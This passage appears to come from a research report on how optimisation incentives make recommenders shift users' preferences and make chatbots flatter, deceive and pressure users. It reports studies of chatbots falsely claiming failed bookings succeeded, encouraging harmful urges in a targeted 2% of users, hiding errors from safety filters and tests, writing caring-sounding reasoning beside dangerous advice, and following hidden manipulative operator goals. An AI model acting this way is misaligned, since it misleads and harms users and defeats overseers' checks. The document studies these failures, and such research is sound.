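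The incentive can also be revealed without selection. The researchers tried Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and no outer loop, and 10 of 30 agents mostly cooperated. An agent that rarely changes its action usually cooperates after having cooperated and defects after having defected. It therefore mostly records a reward of 0 for cooperating and −½ for defecting, which makes cooperation look better than it is. This happened only from a specially chosen starting point, so the failure is possible but may not be common. A recommender with a myopic objective, like the ranking step in X's published code, therefore isn't guaranteed to behave myopically.

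### Why context swapping worked in the tests but not in the feed

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. They run several copies of the environment and move each learner to a different copy at every step. A learner that sacrifices reward in one step leaves the benefit to the next learner in that copy, so the sacrifice no longer gives it an advantage over its rivals.

In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen with ordinary training. The main exception was a population of 10 agents with selection after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the Q-learning experiments, context swapping stopped every agent from settling on cooperation.

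They then simulated a news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a topic to a user always increased that user type's interest in it, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. Twenty recommenders learned to predict clicks, with or without selection for accuracy every ten steps. Selection made them accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. These extra changes appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a weak system may look safe because it can't yet exploit the incentive. The researchers programmed the simulated users to react this way, so the experiment shows what selection adds to an existing effect and gives no evidence about real readers.

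Context swapping did not noticeably reduce this drift. One likely reason is that the twenty copies of the environment begin with identical users but diverge, so what works in one may not work in the next. Another is that a user's increased interest in a topic benefits only recommenders that show the same topic again, so swapping can still favour recommenders that follow the trend. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the next agent gains from earlier cooperation whatever it does.

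### Path-specific objectives

A designer can also try to remove the incentive itself. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) points out that different training methods can produce different diagrams, and therefore different incentives. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses this fact to train a system as if a particular arrow were missing from the diagram.

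The designer first declares part of the environment "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify what that part should be like and easy to harm it through deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are an example. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on the simulated news feed. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, because they assumed that a feed may reasonably win loyalty by serving users well.

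Let Z be the user's interests, a the recommendation under consideration and ā some default recommendation. Ordinary training and a path-specific objective then maximise different quantities:

ordinary: expected reward from a, if interests develop as they would after a

path-specific: expected reward from a, if interests develop as they would after ā

The system still gets credit for later clicks, but not for clicks it gains by changing the user's interests. To calculate this, the designer has to estimate how those interests would have developed by default. The designer can freeze them at their current value, much like the model of initial preferences described in the previous section. Alternatively, the designer can write down a rule for how interests usually develop, or simulate what would happen under a trusted policy.

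These choices can lead to different recommendations. In the earlier outrage example, suppose a friend's influence would raise the user's probability of clicking on outrage, initially 0.3, by 0.05 with each showing, whatever the feed did. A permanently frozen model would never recommend outrage. A correct rule would recommend it from the fourth showing, when that probability would have reached 0.45, above the 0.4 for mixed content. A designer who overestimated the friend's influence would again reward the feed for changes it had caused.

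The path-specific objective gives up some reward by design. In another test, an agent can take a long path to an ice cream for a reward of 1, or push a person into a river and take the short path for a reward of 10. Ordinary training leads it to push the person, while the path-specific objective leads it to take the long path. In the simulated feed, though, users' interests drifted more slowly with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer.

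Removing the incentive would be harder on a real platform, which can't directly observe people's interests or how those interests would have developed without its influence. Farquhar and colleagues note that even experiments can't identify the required quantities without further assumptions, except for effects one step ahead. The platform would also need a correct causal diagram, and someone would have to decide on ethical grounds what counts as delicate.

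### A system with no such incentive can still change people

In the simulated feed, even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender caused more, since it showed people their favourite topics more often. The path-specific objective reduced the drift but couldn't stop it.

The method makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand influence from many directions. But they add that the content that most interests a person, given her current views, might also radicalise her. A feed could then radicalise her without aiming to, just by showing her what interests her most.

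The method also lets a system take advantage of changes it caused by accident. If a random move by the agent makes the person fall into the river, the agent will take the short path. If a feed's exploration happens to make someone angrier, the feed could go on to serve her more outrage.

Developers could instead train the system not to change people, but Krueger and colleagues warn that this would also discourage it from changing them through good arguments or evidence. Penalties on preference shifts, which a later section covers, have the same problem. Removing the incentive seems most useful against strategies that give up clicks to change someone, such as polarising users by showing them articles they dislike. It does much less to prevent the gradual drift that comes from giving people what they already want.

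### What the feed may show, and how often

A platform can also restrict what a trained recommender can do. If it removed outraged posts from the pool of candidates, the recommender in the example couldn't gain anything by showing them. Real content is harder to sort than the posts in the example, and the effect of removing it is uncertain. *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found, in four experiments with just under 9,000 people, that more partisan recommendations on a YouTube-like site had no detectable polarising effect on attitudes in the short term. This weakens the case for rapid polarisation, but is little evidence of what years of such recommendations might do.

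A less drastic measure is to limit repetition. Suppose that, in the outrage example, the platform allows no more than five outraged posts in every ten. The best total over ten showings falls from 6.25 clicks to 4.5, which is still more than the 4.0 for mixed content, so changing the user still increases clicks. With a limit of three in ten, changing her no longer increases clicks over ten showings, but it does over twenty, with 8.85 clicks against 8.0, assuming her anger doesn't fade between posts. A limit that works for one session may therefore fail if the system optimises over several.

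Users can also limit how repetitive a feed becomes by leaving. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), 12 participants said they had stopped using a platform or switched to another when its recommendations became too repetitive or no longer matched their interests. One had watched a couple of videos about OpenAI and then got a flood of AI content, which had subsided when he returned after a break. Platforms therefore have a commercial reason to vary a feed, but only enough to keep people from leaving. Regulators may want more variety than that. Yicai Global's *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down* reported that platforms were adjusting their feeds under official pressure over information bubbles, but that an official still complained about the quality of their recommendations.

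### What the system knows about the user

The polarising recommender in the previous section had to learn whether a user leaned left or right before choosing which articles to show her. If it had been unable to record her responses, it couldn't have targeted her this way. But the incentive would remain, and some strategies don't need any personal data. For example, the recommender in the outrage example can use the same strategy on everyone.

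It is also hard to keep information about a user's interests from a feed. In the TikTok audit *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), researchers searched for a topic on a new account, watched 25 videos about it, and then went to the feed and watched only videos on that topic. Of the next 200 videos, 89 were on topic when the topic was cooking, 89 when it was sports betting, and 76 when it was fitness. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that watching some videos for longer was enough to personalise a feed, without any likes or follows. Removing the like button would therefore probably leave the system with plenty of information.

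Turning personalisation off changes how people use TikTok. In *For you vs. for everyone*, 88 users spent a week with their normal feed and then a week with a less personalised one. In the second week they opened the app less often, spent less time on it and reported better self-regulation, but they also enjoyed it less. Since everyone had the normal feed first, some of the difference could have come from taking part in the study or from ordinary changes between weeks. Gugushvili describes a larger two-week experiment with 612 people in the EU, in which turning off personalisation reduced problematic use but had no measurable effect on mental health or political polarisation. Both results could simply mean that a worse-matched feed is easier to put down, so they don't show that the personalised feed had been changing what people wanted.

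### Autoplay and endless scroll

With autoplay, users don't have to decide whether to keep watching when a video ends. In the previous section's model of the potato-chip host, this acts like making the videos more moreish, even though the videos don't change.

*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) measured autoplay's effect by randomly assigning 76 regular viewers to keep it on or turn it off for 10 to 17 days. Turning it off reduced viewing by an average of 21 minutes a day and shortened sessions by 17 minutes, although the gap between videos grew by only about 24 seconds. The time between sessions didn't change. Participants disagreed about whether the convenience was worth it, so they didn't necessarily regret the extra time they spent watching with autoplay on.

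The policy for recommendations on the page where a video plays may also affect whether people continue to another video. The case study in *WatchLens* (2026), a platform for testing video recommenders, varied only this policy and kept the home feed, the pool of videos and the interface the same. The results were consistent with such an effect.

Endless scroll removes natural stopping points, and the European Commission wants TikTok to disable it, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*. *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways to restore stopping points with 104 people over seven days. After 15 minutes of scrolling, an app showed a pop-up suggesting a break, gradually made the screen harder to view, or made the phone vibrate more and more. The pop-up stopped people fastest overall and worked best for impulsive users,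 but people's opinion of it fell quickly if they didn't stop at once. Ratings of the visual version held up better. Every long session triggered one of the three, so the study can rank them but can't show how much longer people would have scrolled without any.

Features such as autoplay and endless scroll can also affect the recommender's incentive. If people in the outrage example usually stopped after two or three posts, before outrage could increase their clicks, a recommender trained on clicks within a session would have no incentive to make them angrier. Autoplay or endless scroll could create that incentive by lengthening sessions, even if the training objective stayed the same.

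### Retraining and A/B tests as an outer loop

Platforms regularly retrain their recommenders on new data, which include users' reactions to earlier recommendations. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) models this with two main settings: the probability that a user takes a recommendation instead of choosing independently, and the interval between retrainings. In *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025) point out that the usual test, which checks a model's predictions against stored data, measures performance at only one moment. They propose testing how well models retain old patterns and learn new ones across retrainings.

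A field experiment suggests how much this loop can matter. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a 2022 campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips telling viewers to go to sleep, and the platform boosted these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users, until each had received one. In a sample of 200,000 people, the treatment group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its total use by 2.18%. Usage stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

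Luo and colleagues argue that the clips revealed an appetite for celebrity content that the recommender had underestimated, and that it then learned to supply more. The random assignment is good evidence that the campaign, which was meant to get people to sleep, increased usage instead. Their explanation is less certain, because the researchers did not randomise whether the recommender learned from the campaign. The clips reached 18.5% of the treatment group and 2.3% of the control group, so nearly all the increase must have come from about a sixth of the treatment group. That is a remarkably large effect for a single clip under thirty seconds long.

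Retraining on the next click doesn't by itself reward a recommender for its later effects on people, though the Q-learning result shows that learning from its own past behaviour can sometimes have a similar effect. But the A/B tests described in the previous section also select among versions, much as population-based training does. Krueger and colleagues did not study A/B tests, and real ones compare far fewer versions, so it is unclear how similar the two are. Even if every version predicts only the next click, the engineers may be running an outer loop with a horizon as long as the test.

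Giving users a randomly chosen version at each showing would be a form of context swapping. In the outrage example, this would cut the outrage version's average over ten showings from 0.625 clicks per showing to about 0.51. The outrage version would still beat the mixed version's 0.4, because it would be shown to users whom earlier outraged posts had already changed. If the engineers used new people for every showing, the mixed version would win by 0.4 to 0.3. That test would remove the reward for making people angrier, but it would miss any lasting benefit, such as a reader slowly discovering a subject she loves.

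## How training on human approval makes chatbots flatter and mislead

A recommender's reward comes from clicks, while in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) a chatbot's reward comes from people's judgements of its replies. If people approve of the wrong things, training can teach the chatbot to do them. Sycophancy is the best-known example, and it often gets worse during RLHF, even though RLHF is supposed to make models behave better.

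*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) identifies the conditions under which training on human approval makes chatbots more sycophantic. It traces how a bias among the people who compare replies passes into the learned reward and then into the chatbot's behaviour.

### From comparisons to a reward

Raters see a prompt and two possible replies, and choose the better one. A company can't ask people about every reply a chatbot writes during training, so it trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each reply a score, r. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores gives the probability that people will prefer one reply to the other:

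P(reply 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two replies have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring reply 1. If 55% of raters prefer reply 1, its score is about 0.2 higher than reply 2's, and if 73% do, it is about 1 higher.

In one of Shapira and colleagues' prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think, wrongly, that it can. Suppose 55% of raters prefer a reply that agrees with the user over one that corrects them. The reply that agrees then earns 0.2 more reward.

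### From the reward to the replies

Training adjusts the chatbot to earn more reward, but also penalises it for moving away from its base policy, which is how it replied before this stage. The objective is:

expected reward − (1/β) × distance from the base policy

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. β is the optimisation pressure, and a larger β reduces the penalty for moving away from the base policy. At the exact optimum, each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr).

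Suppose 30% of the base policy's replies agree with the false belief about muscle, and every agreeing reply scores 0.2 more than every correcting one. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2β).

| Optimisation pressure, β | Multiplier on the odds | Replies that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.22 | 34% |
| 2 | 1.49 | 39% |
| 5 | 2.72 | 54% |
| 10 | 7.39 | 76% |

At β = 1, the multiplier matches the raters' odds, 55 to 45. At β = 10, training has in effect applied those odds ten times, so a slight preference among raters has produced a chatbot that endorses the mistake about three times in four.

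Real rewards vary from reply to reply, and the theorem that Shapira and colleagues prove allows for this. Let g be 1 if a reply agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

change in the agreement rate = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

The covariance and the expectation are both over replies from the base policy. Agreement increases if and only if agreeing replies have a higher average value of e^(βr) than correcting ones. If p is the base rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are those averages for agreeing and correcting replies, the covariance is p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀). With β = 2 in the example, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.492 ≈ 0.103. Dividing by the expectation, 1.148, gives the 9-percentage-point rise in the table.

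Because of the factor p(1 − p), training has little effect on how often the model's replies agree with a user's belief if such agreement is very rare in the base model. The same reward gap at β = 5 that raises agreement from 30% to 54% would raise it from 1% to only 2.7%.

When β is small, the formula reduces to a comparison of average rewards:

change ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

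This is the mean-gap condition. A little optimisation increases sycophancy if agreeing replies earn more on average, and reduces it if they earn less.

When training pressure is strong, average rewards can mislead, because a few replies with very high rewards dominate. Suppose every agreeing reply earns 1, while nine corrections in ten earn 0 and the tenth, which is unusually good, earns 3. Agreement has the higher average reward, and at β = 0.5 its share of replies rises from 30% to 34%. At β = 2 its share falls to 7%, because training heavily favors the corrections that earn 3. Rare agreeing replies with very high rewards could instead make agreement more common. A developer who checks only the gap between average rewards may therefore predict the wrong direction.

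Companies can also use a reward model without further training, by generating N replies and showing the user the one that scores highest. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for this method, known as best-of-N. Because the method uses only the ranking of the replies, the size of the gap between their scores may not matter. If agreeing replies always score higher, even slightly, the user sees agreement whenever at least one of the N replies agrees. If each reply has a 30% chance of agreeing, that happens 51% of the time with two replies and 76% with four.

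### How the raters' bias creates the gap

Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one can create a gap between the two groups. Shapira and colleagues summarise the bias in these mixed pairs as follows, where P is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing reply:

B = average of log(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

If the Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the raters' choices and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, B exactly equals the mean reward gap.

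The reward can favour correction on average even when most raters choose agreement. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies win 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the terrible replies pull the average down so far that B is negative, at about −0.09.

Raters' choices may also fail to fit the model. People might prefer A to B and B to C but C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. In that case, B guarantees a gap in favour of agreement only if it exceeds ε/(δ(1 − δ)). Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting P, and the true and predicted probabilities all lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, B would have to exceed 0.22. The 55% preference in the muscle example would fall just short of that, so the theorem couldn't be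 used to determine whether the reward favoured agreement.

B measures a preference for the user's side, whichever side that is. Raters could favour agreement with both left-wing and right-wing users, so collecting equal numbers of prompts from each group wouldn't remove the bias.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might have this bias. Agreement may seem kinder, even to a rater who knows that the user is wrong. This fits an earlier finding by Sharma and colleagues that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Alternatively, the rater may share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. They did not test this, but a thumbs-up button does collect ratings from the person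 who wrote the prompt.

### What public reward models favour

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions where the user had either added a wrong suggestion or challenged the chatbot's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 replies under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to correct any mistake. They then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

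Agreeing with the user's mistake had a higher average reward than telling the truth for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an answer, and similar across three reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Truthful answers had the higher reward for most prompts, which is some evidence that training on human approval doesn't always teach flattery. But rewarding the user's mistake more highly on a third of such questions is still a serious defect.

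The researchers next applied best-of-N to a separate model. Sycophancy increased with N on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. The same model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

The 30% to 40% figure is less certain than this pattern. The two sets of instructions may have changed the tone of the replies as well as their content, so some of the measured gap could come from the reward models scoring encouraging language higher. Some prompts also contain no false belief, such as one where the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue. Companies often use much larger, private reward models, which may favour agreement more or less than these do.

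### The agreement penalty

If a developer can't remove the raters' bias, it can correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues looked for the policy that stays as close as possible to the normal result of RLHF, measured by KL divergence, but agrees with false beliefs no more often than the base policy. They proved that there is exactly one, and that a developer can reach it by subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of every reply that agrees with a false belief:

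λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀))

In the muscle example, λ is 0.2 at any β. The penalty cancels the advantage of agreeing, so the agreement rate stays at 30%. The penalty therefore stops training from making sycophancy worse but doesn't reduce the sycophancy that was already there.

Setting a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so a developer would more likely use one value for all of them. A penalty of 0.2, for example, would be too harsh on a prompt where agreement earns an extra 0.1 and too lenient on one where it earns an extra 0.3.

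Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found less sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. It remains unclear whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than cruder penalties do.

The penalty also needs software that can detect agreement, and training would push the chatbot to exploit that software's mistakes. For example, the chatbot might stop writing "you're right" and instead mention only the facts that support the user. The developer must also know which beliefs are false. Developers can check the answers to trivia questions, but they have no list of correct answers for whether someone treated a friend badly or should invest in a strange business.

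### How often chatbots side with users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, endorsed something a user had done or planned to do.

The Decoder reported a case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins and asked whether that was wrong. The top human reply on Reddit explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o told the user that their intention to clean up was "commendable" and that it was unfortunate the park had no bins.

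Cheng and colleagues report that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, averaged over three sets of queries:

- On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and models did so 48 points more often, which would be about 87%.
- On Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong, models sided with the author in 51% of cases. The human rate is zero because the researchers selected posts with that verdict.
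- On descriptions of harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document, models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The general requests give the fairest comparison, since people's answers could have gone either way. The percentages leave out replies that took no clear side. For the harmful acts, the 47% therefore covers only about 1,430 of 6,560 cases for the typical model. It explicitly endorsed perhaps a tenth of all the acts, which is still hundreds of endorsements per model.

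### Why users' approval rewards this

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict in which most people would think they were wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, the researchers randomly assigned 800 people to a sycophantic or a critical version of a chatbot, and each person discussed a conflict from their own life with it over eight turns.

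After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In one of the imagined conflicts, changing the tone from neutral to warm made no significant difference to these effects. In the other, telling participants that the advice came from a person instead of an AI made no significant difference either, although they trusted the advice more.

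Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality across the experiments, and said they were more likely to return to the same source of advice. In the live chat, the increase was 13%. Participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair". Many apparently didn't realise that it was simply taking their side, which suggests that its influence was partly covert.

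The study had no neutral version because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so its results can't separate the effect of being flattered from that of being criticised. For training, though, the contrast between affirmation and criticism is the relevant one, because the mixed pairs that create the reward gap contain the same contrast. If people give higher ratings to replies that take their side, a reward learned from those ratings is likely to favour taking the user's side. The study measured what people said they would do, not how many later failed to apologise or came back to the chatbot.

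### The GPT-4o update

A bias like this can get past a company's checks, as it did in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the version that praised the business idea described in the first section. OpenAI reported that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

Besides the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, the update included changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. It also said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. The thumbs-up signal is a plausible but unproven cause, because the company didn't publish an experiment that removed one change at a time.

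It is also somewhat unclear how new the signal was. On 29 April, OpenAI said it already used thumbs-up data to teach its models. In a fuller account three days later, it called the reward signal an addition. The company may have used the ratings in some other way before. According to *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, took the later account to mean that this was the first such reward, and thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

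OpenAI's A/B tests compared the new model with the old one on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These tests were unlikely to catch the problem because they relied on the same kind of approval that the training rewarded. If people prefer flattery, a more flattering model will earn more reward in training and then do better in the A/B test. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and the users in this case were not malicious.

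After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence came only from testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early testing phase for some updates, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

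OpenAI attributed the problem partly to too much focus on short-term feedback, and said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with advice that people like at first and later regret. But as the recommender examples showed, optimizing for the long term can also reward a system for changing its users. Someone who depends on a chatbot's reassurance may report being satisfied with it for years.

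### Training on simulated thumbs-up ratings

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what might happen if a developer optimised a chatbot directly for its users' approval (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. A language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

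They did this in four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated user wanted | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use or violence | To encourage the urge, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | A ticket, hotel room or table, though the booking tool always failed | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
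| Advice on an action | Help deciding whether to try something risky, such as gambling | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | An opinion on a political topic | To agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

The original model behaved well in most of these settings, though it was already fairly sycophantic about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers hadn't asked for any of it, and the training method, which had no special technique for discovering such behaviour, only sampled replies and reinforced the ones that users liked. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

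In the booking setting, the user couldn't see that the tool had failed, so a false confirmation got a better rating than an honest apology. Any user, not just an especially vulnerable one, may give a thumbs-up to a reservation that doesn't exist if they rate the chatbot before the trip.

### Singling out 2% of users

It is less plausible that most people seeking help with an addiction would reward a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, while the others preferred sound advice. Each conversation began with a short profile of the user, like the notes a chatbot might keep in its memory. The gameable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

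Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This could happen even if users' profiles didn't mention gullibility, as long as something in them distinguished the two groups.

The formula from Shapira and colleagues helps to explain why being rare does so little to protect susceptible users. It applies to each prompt separately, and the prompt includes the user's profile. If a profile indicates that the user rewards encouragement, training increases encouragement for similar profiles, and at the optimum the ratings of the other 98% of users don't affect those replies. In practice, training has to include enough such users for the model to learn the pattern. Paid raters are harder to exploit this way because the chatbot usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply.

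### Safeguards and tests that failed

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into every round of training, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. Filtering often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In therapy conversations, the chatbot still learned some harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But it then learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Training still rewarded the chatbot for hiding the booking error,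 and this new way of hiding it was harder to detect.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which a later section describes, often showed no substantial change after the harmful training. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores were no different from the original model's. Safety training sometimes improved the scores without fixing the behaviour. If the behaviour depends on a particular kind of profile, general tests would probably miss it, because they are unlikely to include one. A language model acting as judge could recognise blatant cases but often missed subtler ones, and it was reading conversations like those used in training, which only the developer would normally have.

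### Reasoning that justifies the behaviour

The researchers also let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, where the user couldn't see it. They had not trained it to reason this way. If the chatbot had written that it was exploiting a gullible user, a developer could have caught it by searching its reasoning for such statements.

That was rare. In its reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation, and it often showed a willingness to manipulate people for their supposed benefit. Writing out its reasoning almost never led the model to give better advice. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do.

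The researchers drew no firm conclusion about intent from these passages, and other research has found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The practical problem is clearer, because a developer who relied on the written reasoning might find a caring explanation next to each piece of dangerous advice.

### How much the simulated users matter

No real people took part in these experiments. The researchers told the simulated users what to reward, much as Kasirzadeh and Evans built polarisation into their artificial feed. Real booking tools don't fail every time, and Williams and colleagues accept that it was unrealistic for risky actions to reliably earn better ratings. The experiments therefore can't show how common such behaviour is, or whether 2% is a reasonable estimate of the share of users who would reward it.

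The researchers answer that their argument holds even if only a small minority of real users give this kind of feedback. It seems hard to dispute that some do, given how many people use chatbots and how much the participants in the *Science* study liked having someone take their side. It is less clear that a real chatbot could identify those users. Real profiles are messier than the simulated ones, and real ratings are sparse and noisy, whereas the researchers had a score for every conversation.

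Some evidence comes from real people. In a study from the same period, Wen and colleagues found that RLHF could teach models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. Williams and colleagues think the effect could be stronger with users, since paid raters are harder to exploit. But persuading someone that faulty code works is different from encouraging an addiction, so the study is stronger evidence for the general mechanism than for the worst outcomes.

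A later paper, *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), examined users who deliberately abuse feedback. An attacker with no special access prompts a model to produce a false claim, then rates that reply highly. After training on a small amount of this feedback, a model repeated the false claim to other users. This supports the idea that a few people's ratings can have a large effect on training, although here the effect reached all users, not just those who gave the ratings.

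The GPT-4o update is the closest real case, because it involved actual thumbs-up ratings and millions of users. It supports the prediction that optimising for users' approval can make a chatbot validate harmful impulses. It provides no evidence of targeting, since OpenAI reported a general change in the model's behaviour. A general change is also easier to notice, and users soon shared examples online. If the same training had changed the replies to only 2% of users, the other 98% would have seen nothing strange, and the people affected would probably have given those replies a thumbs-up.

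## How product goals, instructions and personas lead chatbots to pressure users

A chatbot can pressure people even if no one has rewarded it for doing so. The writing used in pre-training includes sales scripts, propaganda and quarrels between lovers, and a model can imitate the tactics in them. The company that runs the chatbot influences what the model imitates by writing the system prompt and choosing the chatbot's personality.

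Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plea to stay follows 0.1% of goodbyes in customer-service chats and 30% in romantic fiction. A model that imitates these conversations, and treats a chat as romantic fiction with a probability of 1%, will plead after about 0.4% of goodbyes. Now suppose the system prompt tells it to play the user's devoted girlfriend, which raises that probability to 80%. The model will then plead after about 24% of goodbyes, although the prompt never mentions pleading. Real models don't sort conversations into just two kinds, and later training can discourage pleading, so it is hard to say how much of a given reply comes from imitation.

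*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report from the Washington nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that design matters even when a chatbot produces a dark pattern that no one intended, because some platforms' chatbots show patterns that others don't (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026).

### Hidden goals in the system prompt

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when an operator gives them a goal and tells them to hide it. Its 1,000 scenarios are divided equally among emotional support, unclear rules, public controversies, shopping and life planning. In one shopping scenario, a person about to retire who can't afford to lose any pension savings has to choose between bank deposits and investments with higher but uncertain returns.

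The model under test plays the assistant, and GPT-4o plays the user. They talk for four rounds, and before each reply the assistant writes reasoning that the user can't see. GPT-4o also judges the conversation, using the reasoning and the replies. It scores 15 strategies, such as fabrication, false urgency and emotional blackmail, from 0 to 10, and rates how well the user kept their independent judgement.

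Of the 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest average total scores, each above 30 out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored significantly lower than these four, though people rate its general ability about as highly.

The researchers also tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 with different instructions. One version added goals such as steering the user towards a particular option, prolonging the conversation or making the user more dependent. A benign version told the assistant to give complete and objective information, respect the user's autonomy and avoid emotional intervention. The table shows how DeepSeek-V3.2's scores differed from those in the ordinary test.

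| Strategy | Added pressure goals | Benign instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging dependence | +0.70 | −1.41 |
| Emotional blackmail | +0.36 | −1.03 |
| Fabrication | −0.47 | −0.60 |
| Faking authority | −0.23 | −0.43 |
| False concessions or promises | −0.23 | −0.39 |

The pressure goals lowered the simulated user's resistance, and the benign instruction raised it. But the benign instruction also led the assistant to use some strategies more often, including vagueness and hiding its own leanings, though these did less to weaken resistance. Yue and colleagues think this may just be cautious phrasing. With GPT-5.4, neither the pressure goals nor the benign instruction changed the user's resistance much, and they attribute this to stronger alignment.

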